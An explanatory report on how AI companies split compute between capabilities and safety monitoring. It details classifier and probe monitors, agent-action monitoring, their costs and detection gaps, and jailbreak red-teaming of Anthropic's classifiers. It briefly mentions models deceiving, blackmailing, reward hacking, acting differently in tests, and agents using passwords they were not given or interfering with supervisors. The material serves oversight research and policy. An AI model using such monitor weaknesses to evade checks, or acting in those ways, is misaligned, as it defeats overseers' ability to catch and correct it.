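# Compute for safety monitoring or for capabilities: what AI companies gain by underspending, and the case for a norm or a requirement

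## How AI companies use compute, and what safety monitoring does

Companies that develop advanced AI models divide large stocks of specialised chips among building stronger models, serving customers and making the models safer. Safety work includes monitoring, which consists of automated checks on what people ask a model to do and what the model then does. Monitoring needs the same kind of chips as the other work, so a company that monitors more has less capacity left for products and research. People disagree about whether this gives companies a reason to monitor too little, and whether a shared norm or a law should set a minimum.

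### Compute, training and inference

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips. The industry usually measures it in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. These are also called GPU-hours, because graphics processing units do much of the computing. Newer chips do far more in an hour than older ones, so analysts convert them to a common unit. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, uses the H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip is rated to perform per second by the H100's rating, about 1,979 trillion. A chip with twice that rating counts as two H100 equivalents.

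Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates compute at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100 equivalents for OpenAI and probably more than a million for Anthropic, out of perhaps 16 million in operation worldwide. Google owned about five million, though roughly half of its AI capacity went to its cloud business.

Training creates a model. Chips process huge amounts of text and other data and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. A large training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference means running the trained model to produce output. One answer takes little compute, but inference continues for as long as the model has users, and the total compute it takes grows with the number of users.

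Capability research consists of the experiments, data work and training runs that aim at a stronger model. It uses a good deal of inference as well as training compute, because researchers run models to test them, to generate training data and, increasingly, to write the code for the next experiment.

### Three uses for the same chips

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company at the leading edge of AI as dividing its compute among capability research (x), safety research (s) and serving customers (i), with

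x + s + i = 1.

Because the shares of compute in the equation add up to 100 percent, an extra percentage point for safety has to come from serving customers or from capability research.

Gan's safety term covers research, meaning experiments that study or reduce the risks of models. The other part of safety compute is monitoring. A company can run a safety experiment once, but a monitor has to run every time there is something to check, so the compute it uses rises with the number of customer requests and agent actions.

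Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed an unusual amount about its compute in the prospectus it published in October 2026, ahead of selling shares to the public. In passages that Gan quotes, the company describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", meaning that the capacity is interchangeable. It allocates the pool among research, model development, customers and internal use, and plans it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". It also states that demand for compute has historically exceeded the capacity available. When that is the case, running a monitor takes chips that another team or customer would otherwise use.

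The pool of compute is not entirely interchangeable. Cloud companies such as Amazon offer Claude through their own services, and Epoch AI notes that a developer may lack the operational control to move that capacity to research. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity made up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's total compute in 2025. Gan also notes a warning in the prospectus that Anthropic could be left with leased infrastructure poorly suited to its needs if they change.

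Most of Anthropic's compute does not serve paying customers. Gan calculates from the company's accounts that serving them took at most 38 percent of compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest, which includes some safety work, went to research, model development, internal use and free users. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) similarly reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in that half-year, less than a third of it to serve Claude's customers. The split can change quickly. Estimates that Gan collects put research and development at about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025.

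There is good evidence that the compute shortage is real. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that compute was Anthropic's largest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion, or about 48 percent of its $11.6 billion revenue. That share had reached 58 percent by the third quarter, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). Money alone does not solve the shortage. *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (dpa-AFX, 2026) describes the company struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

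Customers notice the shortage of compute. The analyst Nick Patience reported a November 2026 survey by the analyst firm Futurum, which found that rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked work at 62 percent of companies using Claude in the previous 30 days, and at 37 percent of those using ChatGPT. Plan allowances are partly a pricing device, so the survey probably overstates the physical shortage, but it shows that many customers would use more inference if they could get it.

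### Why companies monitor models that already refuse

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. This refusal is a tendency spread through the model's weights, and no separate mechanism enforces it. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its developers trained it to withhold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "all models can be jailbroken", and he therefore treats a separate detector as a second line of defence. Someone who gets past the model's training still has to get past the detector, and the company can improve the detector without retraining the model.

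Refusal training is also limited because a model may behave badly when nobody has asked for anything dangerous. Amodei describes training as more like growing something than building it, and says researchers have seen behaviours such as deception, blackmail and cheating by hacking software environments. He adds that such problems may not appear in testing, since models are known to behave differently in different circumstances. A company that accepts this has a reason to keep monitoring a model after release, even if the model did well in tests.

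Amodei worries most about biological weapons. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling a person's likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Amodei disagrees with sceptics who argued in 2023 that models added nothing to what a search engine could find, saying that some key steps and much practical know-how were never available that way. He takes more seriously the objection, which he has rarely seen raised, that people who want to kill at random may lack the patience for months of laboratory work. He grants that this could be true but considers it flimsy protection, because an attack needs to happen only once. A monitor therefore has to search an enormous volume of ordinary traffic for something very rare.

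Chemical weapons raise a similar concern. Cyberattacks differ because criminals and states already use AI to carry them out. Amodei regards cyberattacks as much less likely to kill people and thinks defenders have some hope of keeping up. They are hard to monitor because a security engineer looking for a flaw to fix may ask the same question as an intruder.

Companies also watch for unauthorised actions by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent might delete data, use a password nobody gave it, or interfere with the systems that supervise it. The danger may come from the model itself, even when no user intends harm.

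### A customer's request and the safety classifier

A safety classifier is a model or detector that a company trains to recognise dangerous requests or outputs so that it can block or review them. Amodei describes one that Anthropic has used since mid-2025 to detect and block outputs related to biological weapons. Other designs also check requests. Details vary between companies, but a system that checks both requests and outputs works roughly as follows.

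Suppose a nursing student asks a chatbot how a certain bacterium spreads between hospital patients. Before the main model runs, the company's software sends the question, usually with the earlier conversation, to an input classifier, which scores how likely the request is to fall into a prohibited category. If the score is above the company's chosen threshold, the software shows the student a refusal instead of sending the question to the main model. This question should score low, so it goes on to the model.

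The model writes its answer piece by piece, and an output classifier scores the text as it grows. Checking the output is useful because an innocent-looking question can lead to a dangerous answer. If the score crosses the threshold, the software cuts the answer off. The company may also send the conversation to a more capable model or a staff member for review, and can suspend the account if the reviewer finds a serious attempt at misuse.

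If a service receives 10 million requests a day, 20 of them dangerous, a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand will block about 10,000 harmless requests a day to catch at most 20 dangerous ones. Raising the threshold for blocking reduces these false refusals, which annoy customers, but lets more dangerous requests through. A more accurate classifier could reduce both kinds of error, but it will often be larger and need more compute.

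Engineers try to get around this with a multi-stage monitor, in which a check that uses little compute covers everything and passes only suspicious cases to checks that use more. The first check can be an activation probe, a small detector that takes the monitored model's internal activity as input. The model produces that activity anyway when it runs, so the probe adds little work. Monitoring can still take a noticeable share of the budget. Amodei says Anthropic's classifiers account for close to 5 percent of inference costs for some models.

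### An agent's action and the internal monitor

AI companies use their own agents heavily to write code and run experiments on internal systems. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three things for the public to track: how well a company can oversee and interrupt what agents do on those systems, the share of AI research that AI performs, and the allocation of compute.

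For example, an agent may be asked to speed up a slow test in the company's code. It reads files, makes a change and runs the test. Forty steps in, it issues a command to open a file containing passwords for a different system. If the company checks actions before they run, the software around the agent holds the command and sends it to a monitor, usually another language model. The monitor also receives the original task, the recent steps, the agent's written reasoning where available, and a description of what the agent is permitted to do. It rates how far the command departs from what is permitted.

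The earlier steps would have scored low and gone straight through. The command involving the password file scores high, so the software keeps it on hold and passes the case to a stronger model or alerts an engineer. If there is a harmless explanation, such as the test needing to log in to the other system, the engineer can approve the command. Otherwise, the engineer can refuse it and shut the agent down.

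Checking an agent's actions in advance can prevent damage, but it makes the agent wait. For the many actions that are easy to reverse, a company can let the agent continue and have the monitor review the record shortly afterwards. The risk is that the monitor detects damage only after it has happened.

Monitoring an agent can take a lot of compute because a single step is often hard to judge without context. Opening a password file is routine in some tasks and alarming in others, so the monitor has to process a long record of the agent's work to judge one command, and an agent may issue hundreds of commands a day. When the agent is doing the company's own research, no customer's fee covers the monitoring, and the compute comes out of the research budget. Agents will probably do more of this research in the future. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the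 company's prospectus as a business plan that depends on AI that improves AI, with Anthropic expecting to lose to its rivals if it fails to build it.

### Who sets the amount

Companies largely decide for themselves how much compute monitors receive. Anthropic has a more elaborate structure than most for such decisions. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against those of people the company affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose trustees have no financial stake generally has the power to elect a majority of the board. The seven founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run the company, and that the trust looks like a good governance body but not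 an AI safety body. The directors' duty to balance interests does not specify how much compute a classifier should receive.

Whoever decides how many chips monitoring gets has an immediate reason to give it fewer, because those chips could serve a waiting customer or run an experiment the same day. Gan infers from the prospectus that Anthropic holds back compute it could sell and uses it for research, which suggests that the company values that compute at more than the revenue it would earn. Monitoring less makes harm somewhat more likely, but the harm may never happen, and much of it would fall on people outside the company. The central question is therefore who makes this decision and what that person gains or loses by it.

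## What counts as safety compute

Safety compute is all the compute a company uses to make its models safer, whether for monitoring or for safety research. If researchers train and test a new detector for questions about biological weapons, the compute they use counts as safety research. Once the detector runs on customers' conversations, the compute it uses counts as monitoring.

Safety monitoring uses more compute as customer traffic grows, but safety research doesn't necessarily. If a company reports a single figure for "safety" compute, that figure can rise just because the company has more customers, even if it has cut research.

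### Percentages of different totals

Companies that publish anything about safety compute usually give a percentage. Readers can't work out how much compute that is unless they know what total it is a percentage of.

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, 50 for research and development and 50 for serving customers. Some of the research compute goes to inference by the company's own agents, and monitors cover 10 units of that inference.

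| Statement about safety | Total it refers to | Compute for safety |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute | 100 units | 20 units |
| 6% of research compute | 50 units | 3 units |
| 5% of customer inference | 50 units | 2.5 units |
| 20% of monitored internal inference | 10 units | 2 units |

A promise of 20 percent of all compute amounts to ten times as much here as a 20 percent monitoring overhead on internal agents. The percentages also can't be added together, because they are shares of different totals. A company that uses 6 percent of its research compute and 5 percent of its customer inference for safety uses 5.5 units out of 100, not 11. If it also monitors its agents as in the last row, it uses 7.5 units.

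The percentages that OpenAI and Anthropic have stated are shares of different totals, so nobody can use them to rank the two companies. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent applied to the compute it had secured by that date. Amodei's figure of close to 5 percent applies to the inference costs of some Claude models, and the 6 percent that Anthropic published in September 2026 applies to research and development.

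Safety's share of compute can also change while the amount of safety work stays the same. If the example company doubles its customer inference to 100 units and leaves its research unchanged, its 3 units of safety research are still 6 percent of research compute but fall from 3 to 2 percent of all compute. A classifier that uses less compute lowers the monitoring share even if it catches just as much, which is a problem for any rule that sets a minimum percentage.

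Monitoring overhead is the monitor's compute as a percentage of the compute used by the agent it checks. A monitor that uses as much compute as the agent therefore has an overhead of 100 percent, but it uses half of their combined compute. Two companies with identical systems could report 100 percent and 50 percent if one reports overhead and the other reports the monitor's share of the combined compute.

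Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute, including a line for chips that are switched off or idle, such as spares, machines under repair and new racks not yet in service. Leaving these out makes every other share look larger. Companies would also convert different chips to a common unit before adding them up, and publish the conversion rates.

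Dean and Larsen illustrate the idea with an invented company. It uses 64 percent of its compute for research and development that improves capabilities, 4 percent for other research and development, 4 percent for safeguard classifiers and 19 percent for serving customers. Another 2 percent goes to customer inference that the company also uses for training, and 7 percent is idle. The other research and development makes up about 6 percent of all research and development, and the classifiers use about a fifth as much compute as serving customers does.

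In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) describe the same company after it has moved compute away from capability research. Serving customers now takes 51 percent of its compute, and safeguard classifiers take 11 percent. The classifiers' share has nearly tripled, but it still equals about a fifth of customer inference. The company has many more customers and monitors each about as closely as before. This overhead is therefore usually a better guide to monitoring than the share of all compute.

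### Anthropic's measurement of one week in July 2026

The most detailed public figure for safety research compute comes from Anthropic. In September 2026 Amodei called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown in AI development (which supporters call "pacing"). A few days later Anthropic published the three measurements it wants the public to track. It included compute because it considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development, as quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). Outsiders can count chips and hours more easily than they can count good ideas.

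Anthropic found that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 went to safety research, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The safety share was about 12 percent within AI-driven research, where AI models do much of the work.

Press accounts disagree about what the 12 percent figure measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) presents it as the share of all research and development compute that went to AI-driven work, whatever its purpose. IT之家 presents it as the share of AI-driven research compute that went to safety. IT之家's account is more detailed and is probably right. If so, AI-driven research took at most half of Anthropic's research and development compute that week, because 12 percent of more than half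 would exceed the 6 percent that went to safety in total. The safety share may be higher in AI-driven research because that category excludes the largest training runs, which mostly serve capabilities.

The headline figure from the same release measures something different from these two numbers. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of research and development at Anthropic. To estimate this, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude judge how far AI had automated each kind of work. The result describes who does the work rather than how much compute it takes, since a task that Claude leads may use a handful of chips or thousands.

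Anthropic's 6 percent figure excludes projects that improved both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute that runs its safety classifiers. IT之家 reports that the company therefore considers the estimate conservative. The figure is best read as a minimum for safety research, and it does not show how much compute Anthropic uses to monitor its customers.

Whether a company counts mixed-purpose work can change its published figure more than reallocating chips would. Suppose the example company uses 3 of its 50 research units purely for safety and another 7 on projects that serve both aims. It would report 6 percent if it counted only the pure safety projects and 20 percent if it also counted the mixed ones. Anthropic chose the stricter method, so a rival that included mixed projects could publish a much higher number while doing less safety work.

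Converting Anthropic's figure to a share of all its compute requires knowing how much went to research and development. Gan calculates from the prospectus that research, free users and internal use together accounted for at least 73 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2026. If research and development took around 65 percent, safety research used about 4 percent of Anthropic's compute. This estimate is rough because it combines six months of spending with one week of chip use.

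Anthropic describes its numbers as a snapshot, and a week is a short time to observe a research programme. Large training runs use so much compute that the safety share can change when one starts or stops, even if the safety teams do nothing differently. If research at the example company fell from 50 units to 30 between two large runs, the same 3 units of safety research would rise from 6 percent of research to 10 percent. Regular figures would help distinguish such swings from changes in policy. Reuters reports that Anthropic intends to keep publishing its measurements, and the company also plans to have outside evaluators monitor them.

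Anthropic warns against treating the share as a measure of effort. According to IT之家, the company says safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. A team might spend months designing an experiment that runs in an afternoon. So the 6 percent figure alone is not enough to show neglect, nor does it show that safety researchers had all the compute they wanted. That would require knowing how many of their experiments were waiting for chips, which Anthropic's figures do not cover.

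### Why some researchers prefer to over-count capabilities

Anthropic's strict treatment of mixed work resembles a rule that several advocates of pacing have proposed. They want legislation or voluntary commitments to limit the compute that companies use to make models more capable. Such a limit requires a standard definition of capability work. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, suggests that companies separately report their compute for AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that auditors check the reports. Auditors can only check them if everyone agrees on what belongs in each category.

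In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) start with two requirements for the definition. First, a large cut in compute for capabilities activities should slow AI progress by a large amount, even if companies adjust or relabel their work to escape the limit. Second, the definition should be simple enough that reasonable experts mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

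Westover and Sheffield point out that a very simple definition, which counts everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity, meets all these conditions. They give two reasons for accepting a more complicated one. First, companies could use the compute they aren't allowed to spend on capabilities to improve safety. Second, letting outsiders use the models spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do, so it would be a mistake to restrict that use along with the research.

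Westover and Sheffield therefore exclude some kinds of work from the capability total, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". They would consider counting one or both as capabilities if auditors found it too hard to judge what is narrow. Because narrow product development is excluded, compute outside the capability total is not necessarily safety compute and could, for example, go to improving a phone app.

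Any boundary between safety and capabilities compute will misclassify some projects. Westover and Sheffield would much rather count a harmless project as capabilities than miss real capability work. A safety experiment wrongly counted against the limit uses up some of the company's allowance, but the limit still slows development. If a large training project is wrongly exempted, the limit may achieve very little. The company also knows far more about its projects than an auditor does and gains from describing a borderline one as safety, so mistakes are likely to favour the company unless the definition counts borderline projects as capabilities.

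Activities that use little compute hardly affect the total, so an auditor can ignore a dispute over how to classify an experiment that ran on eight chips for a day and concentrate on the few projects that use most of the capacity. This makes the audit much more manageable, because a great deal of research with an unclear purpose uses little compute.

Over-counting capability compute can discourage useful safety work. Under a limit on capability compute, a safety team whose method also improves models has to compete with training runs for the same allowance. The company may then prefer safety projects that don't improve models, even when one that does would reduce risk more. Westover and Sheffield think the boundary is too blurred for any definition, including theirs, to measure accurately what improves capabilities. Their approach suits a limit on capability compute, and it would also suit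 a minimum for safety compute, because under either rule a company gains by calling borderline work safety. It is less suitable for measuring how much useful safety work a company does, since it leaves much of that work out.

### Hard cases

Dean and Larsen use a similarly strict rule. They define capability compute as compute with any positive effect on capabilities, including work that also benefits safety. Elsewhere in the proposal, they define non-capability research as research whose side effects on capabilities are "minimal". The two definitions could give different results, because much safety research has some small effect on capabilities. They accept that a crisp definition is hard to give, but they think the exact wording matters little as long as companies cannot use the exempt compute for work that greatly improves capabilities.

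Training a model to follow instructions shows why a strict rule is attractive. Under a looser rule, a company could call almost all of this training safety work, because a model that ignores instructions is hard to control. After a model has learned from a huge body of text, developers train it further on examples of good answers, or reward it for answers that people prefer. This makes the model more useful and also teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. A company that cared only about sales would do nearly all of the same training, so it makes sense to count it as capability research, as both Anthropic's rule and Dean and Larsen's would. The exception is a training run done only to teach the model to refuse certain requests, such as questions about nerve agents. Few customers would pay for that, and the company can record its compute separately.

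Interpretability research, which studies the computation inside a model, is harder to classify because its uses may emerge later. Suppose a safety team looks for internal signs that a model is lying. Six months later, colleagues find that the same method reveals which training documents make the model worse at mathematics, and they use it to choose better data. An auditor who judges work by its effects would classify the original experiment as capability research, though nobody could have known this at the time. Judging by purpose avoids this problem but relies on the company to describe its purpose honestly. A reasonable compromise would be to count the original experiment as safety research and everything the company spends on choosing better data as capability research. This fails if the company planned the second use from the start, so an auditor would want to see the project's early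 documents.

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help someone do things like build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They do not change the model and usually take place before release, so they are safety research rather than monitoring. Dean and Larsen include evaluations in a company's internal inference, which they divide by its effect on capabilities. The classification depends on how the company uses the results. If the company uses them to decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards, the tests are safety research. If engineers use the same hacking exercises to train the next model to program better, at least that later use is capability research. Companies also run many evaluations only to see whether a new model beats the old one, and those are not safety work.

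A monitor that also catches ordinary bugs presents a different problem. In a typical week, a monitor that checks a company's coding agents for unauthorised actions might find one agent trying to use a password it should not have, and 50 that are stuck in a loop or about to delete the wrong folder. Catching these ordinary mistakes saves engineers time and speeds up research, so a rule that counts any benefit to capabilities would classify the whole monitor as capability compute. It would be odd for the company to get no credit for one of its most useful safeguards.

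Dean and Larsen's proposal offers a practical way to handle such a monitor. The company would log monitoring as its own type of work and link each entry to the work being monitored. An auditor could then calculate the overhead separately for the company's own agents and for its customers, without deciding how much of the benefit was safety. The log would also show who ran the monitor and on which model. The published categories are less clear, because they describe safeguard classifiers only as monitors that check for misuse. A company that adopted the scheme would need to state which category it uses for monitors of its own agents.

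A monitor should count as monitoring compute even if the company would have bought it just to catch bugs, because it checks what the agents do. It is weak evidence that the company is sacrificing anything for safety, though, since the engineers' time it saves covers its cost. A monitor that looks only for rare and catastrophic actions may run for years without saving engineers any time, and its compute is easier to cut when chips are short.

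## What safety monitoring costs

The compute a company would save by cutting a monitor depends mainly on the monitor's size relative to the model it checks, the share of traffic it reads, and how often it passes a case to a check that uses more compute.

Larger checkers use more compute because a language model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up its weights) for every token it processes. A token is a word or part of a word. A checker with a quarter of the main model's parameters therefore adds about 25 percent to the compute if it reads the same text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a checker as capable as the main model could double the compute. Nearly all of that added compute would go to reading harmless requests.

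### A separate classifier on all traffic

Anthropic published the first detailed figures for a system of this kind in early 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model wrote questions and answers of both kinds, and the researchers used them to train two classifiers, one for what users ask and one for what the monitored model answers. To cover a new danger, the company can edit the list and generate new examples.

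The researchers then invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works on most dangerous questions in a field. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent more than 3,000 hours on it, an estimate based on usage logs. Some extracted harmful information, but nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

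The prototype refused many more harmless requests than later versions did, so Sharma and colleagues built more practical classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to block information about chemical weapons. In an automated test, the model refused more than 95 percent of new jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14 percent without them. The classifiers increased inference compute by 23.7 percent and the share of real requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points.

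These costs are for the second system, but the 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the prototype. The results therefore show that strong protection and a fairly cheap classifier were each possible, but they are weaker evidence that a company could have both at once.

### Detectors that reuse the main model's work

An activation probe avoids the expense of having a second model read the conversation. As the main model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which represent what the model has worked out so far. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

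score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number into that range. Engineers find w and b by training the probe on many harmful and harmless examples.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates the saving in compute for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters. A probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running even a small separate model with four billion parameters takes about eight billion operations per token, some 20,000 times as many.

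Anthropic had already tested in 2025 whether such simple probes could detect dangerous requests well enough. For *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained several detectors on about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. They compared probes with separate classifiers that cost 0.6, 2, 9 and 25 percent as much to run as the main model. The best of the cheapest probes, with an assumed cost of 0.1 percent, performed between the 2 percent and 9 percent classifiers. The researchers also retrained a copy of the model's last layer and reused everything before it. This slightly outperformed the 25 percent classifier, at an assumed cost of about 4 percent.

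The costs of the probes and the retrained layer are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models secret. The test was also fairly easy. It included prompts written to attack other classifiers, but nobody had tried to defeat these detectors.

### The cost of a two-stage monitor

When a probe decides what a larger classifier reads, the combined cost is

cost = c1 + p × c2

where c1 is the cost of the first check, c2 is the cost of the second check if it read everything, and p is the share of traffic that the first check passes on. Both costs are percentages of the inference compute being monitored.

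Suppose a probe costs 0.2 percent and passes 5 percent of traffic to a classifier that costs 25 percent. The monitor adds

0.2 + 0.05 × 25 = 1.45 percent.

Running the classifier on everything would add 25 percent, about 17 times as much.

Most of the 1.45 percent comes from the second stage, so the total depends heavily on p. Dangerous requests are so rare that nearly everything the probe passes on is harmless, which makes p almost equal to the probe's false-alarm rate. A company can lower p by training a better probe. It can also raise the score a request needs before the probe passes it on, which takes no research but keeps more of the dangerous requests from reaching the second stage.

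The formula also shows why the first stage has to use very little compute. Before Anthropic used a probe as the first stage, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tried a monitor in which both stages were language models. The first model was about a third of the size of the second and passed on about 10 percent of traffic. If running the second model on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the monitor takes 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77 percent of that. Replacing the first model with a probe that passed on 5.5 percent of traffic should have reduced the total to about 0.055 units, or an eighth, and the researchers report a roughly eightfold reduction.

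### What the 2026 systems achieved

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared four systems for blocking information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a serious failure whenever an attack got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| Anthropic system | Compute (first system = 100) | Real requests refused | Serious failures in testing |
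|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier reading question and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two stages, both language models | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe first, then a language model | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The last system used about a fortieth as much compute as the second. Two-stage checking accounts for only part of this reduction, since an updated, more efficient version of the single classifier had already cut compute use to a third on its own. If the first system added about 24 percent to inference compute, as the 2025 version did, the last would add less than 1 percent. This estimate is rough because the systems protected different Claude models.

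The paper compares its final refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 2025 figure of 0.38 percentage points. Most of that improvement does not come from the probe. The paper's own rerun of the older design refused only 0.073 percent of requests, and two systems in the table refused fewer than the final one.

Amodei's figure of close to 5 percent of inference costs for some models dates from the same month, January 2026. He writes that the classifiers "cut into our margins" but does not break the figure down. Some of those models may still have used older classifiers. The percentage may also vary because the main models differ in size while the classifier stays the same. If a probe passes 5.5 percent of traffic to a classifier as large as the model it protects, the second stage alone adds 5.5 percent to inference costs. The same classifier adds a much smaller percentage for a model ten times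 its size, so monitoring raises costs proportionally most for a company's smallest and cheapest products.

Google DeepMind applied probes to a harder problem, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, which often look like ordinary programming or defensive security work. Kramár and colleagues tested the probes on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with language models instructed to do the same job. The probe they selected cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model.

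| Error in Google DeepMind's test | Gemini 2.5 Flash as checker | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Direct requests for attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Deliberately disguised requests missed | 20.7% | 42.5% |

The probe matched the language model on direct requests and did much worse on disguised ones. When the researchers let the probe decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8 percent, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall error was lower than with either alone. A setting that cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything still slightly beat Flash. The margins of error are wide, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The overall error also counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack, so a company more worried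 about attacks might prefer a different setting. Google has since put probes into the versions of Gemini that the public uses.

More recent probes monitor agents' actions as well as users' requests. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Reflection AI built for its model Beam. It has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a short running summary of the session from token to token, so each score reflects what happened earlier. When allowed to flag at most 5 percent of a difficult set of harmless sessions, it detected 93.1 percent of harmful passages in new sessions, while a monitor that used the large language model Kimi K3 to read the text detected 72.7 percent.

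With 64 people using Beam at once, the probe reduced the model's output by 0.6 percent. That figure excludes the extra GPU that the probe ran on. If the main model occupied eight GPUs, a ninth would add 12.5 percent to the hardware, although such a small probe would probably leave most of that GPU free for other work.

### Why agents cost more to watch

OpenAI expanded its internal monitoring in August 2026 after a security incident and early signs that its next model, Astra, had dangerous hacking skills. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored, though the share varies substantially between kinds of training and evaluation.

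The system starts with detectors that read the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute at each stage. The investigators check the agent's actions, its written reasoning where available, and the full sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) later listed four automated layers: probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. Human staff then respond.

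For models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI requires this monitoring for all tests that involve tools and for reinforcement learning with tools. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, so it can involve a huge number of agent sessions in which the model tries things nobody planned. For Astra, the requirement covers every use with tools.

The two-stage formula shows how an overhead of 20 percent can arise. Suppose a probe costs 0.2 percent and passes 10 percent of an agent's activity to an investigator that uses twice as much compute as the original run. The monitor then adds

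0.2 + 0.10 × 200 = 20.2 percent.

A third stage adds another term to the formula. If the probe passes 10 percent of activity to a reviewer that uses half as much compute as the run did on the same activity, the reviewer adds 5 percent. If the reviewer then passes a fifth of its cases to an investigator that uses seven and a half times as much compute as the run did on them, the investigator adds another 15 percent. The total is again 20.2 percent, but about three quarters of it goes to investigating 2 percent of the activity. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's actual mix may be quite different.

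Checking an AI agent's actions takes more compute than checking a chatbot's replies, partly because judging those actions depends so much on context. A fairly small classifier can learn to recognise text about making nerve gas, but judging whether an agent should have opened a certain file may require a model about as capable as the agent. A model investigating such a case may also write out its reasoning, which takes more compute than producing a single score.

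Monitoring takes more compute when records are long. If an agent takes 100 steps of 1,000 tokens each, a monitor that reads the record once processes 100,000 tokens, while one that starts again from the beginning after every step processes about five million. Engineers avoid most of this repetition by caching (storing the results of earlier reading), but caching takes memory and does not help when a different model takes over the review.

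Harmless agent work also often looks suspicious. Coding agents routinely use passwords, delete files and connect to other machines, and an agent in a hacking test is supposed to break into something. By contrast, few ordinary chats touch on biological weapons. The first stage therefore probably passes on a larger share of agent activity than of chats, and each case it passes on costs more to examine.

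The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute the system monitors, and that a spokesperson described the cost as internal research that customers will not pay for. The amount is apparently significant. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told journalist Alex Heath that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems, according to a passage quoted on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi.

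### Delay, false refusals, staff time and privacy

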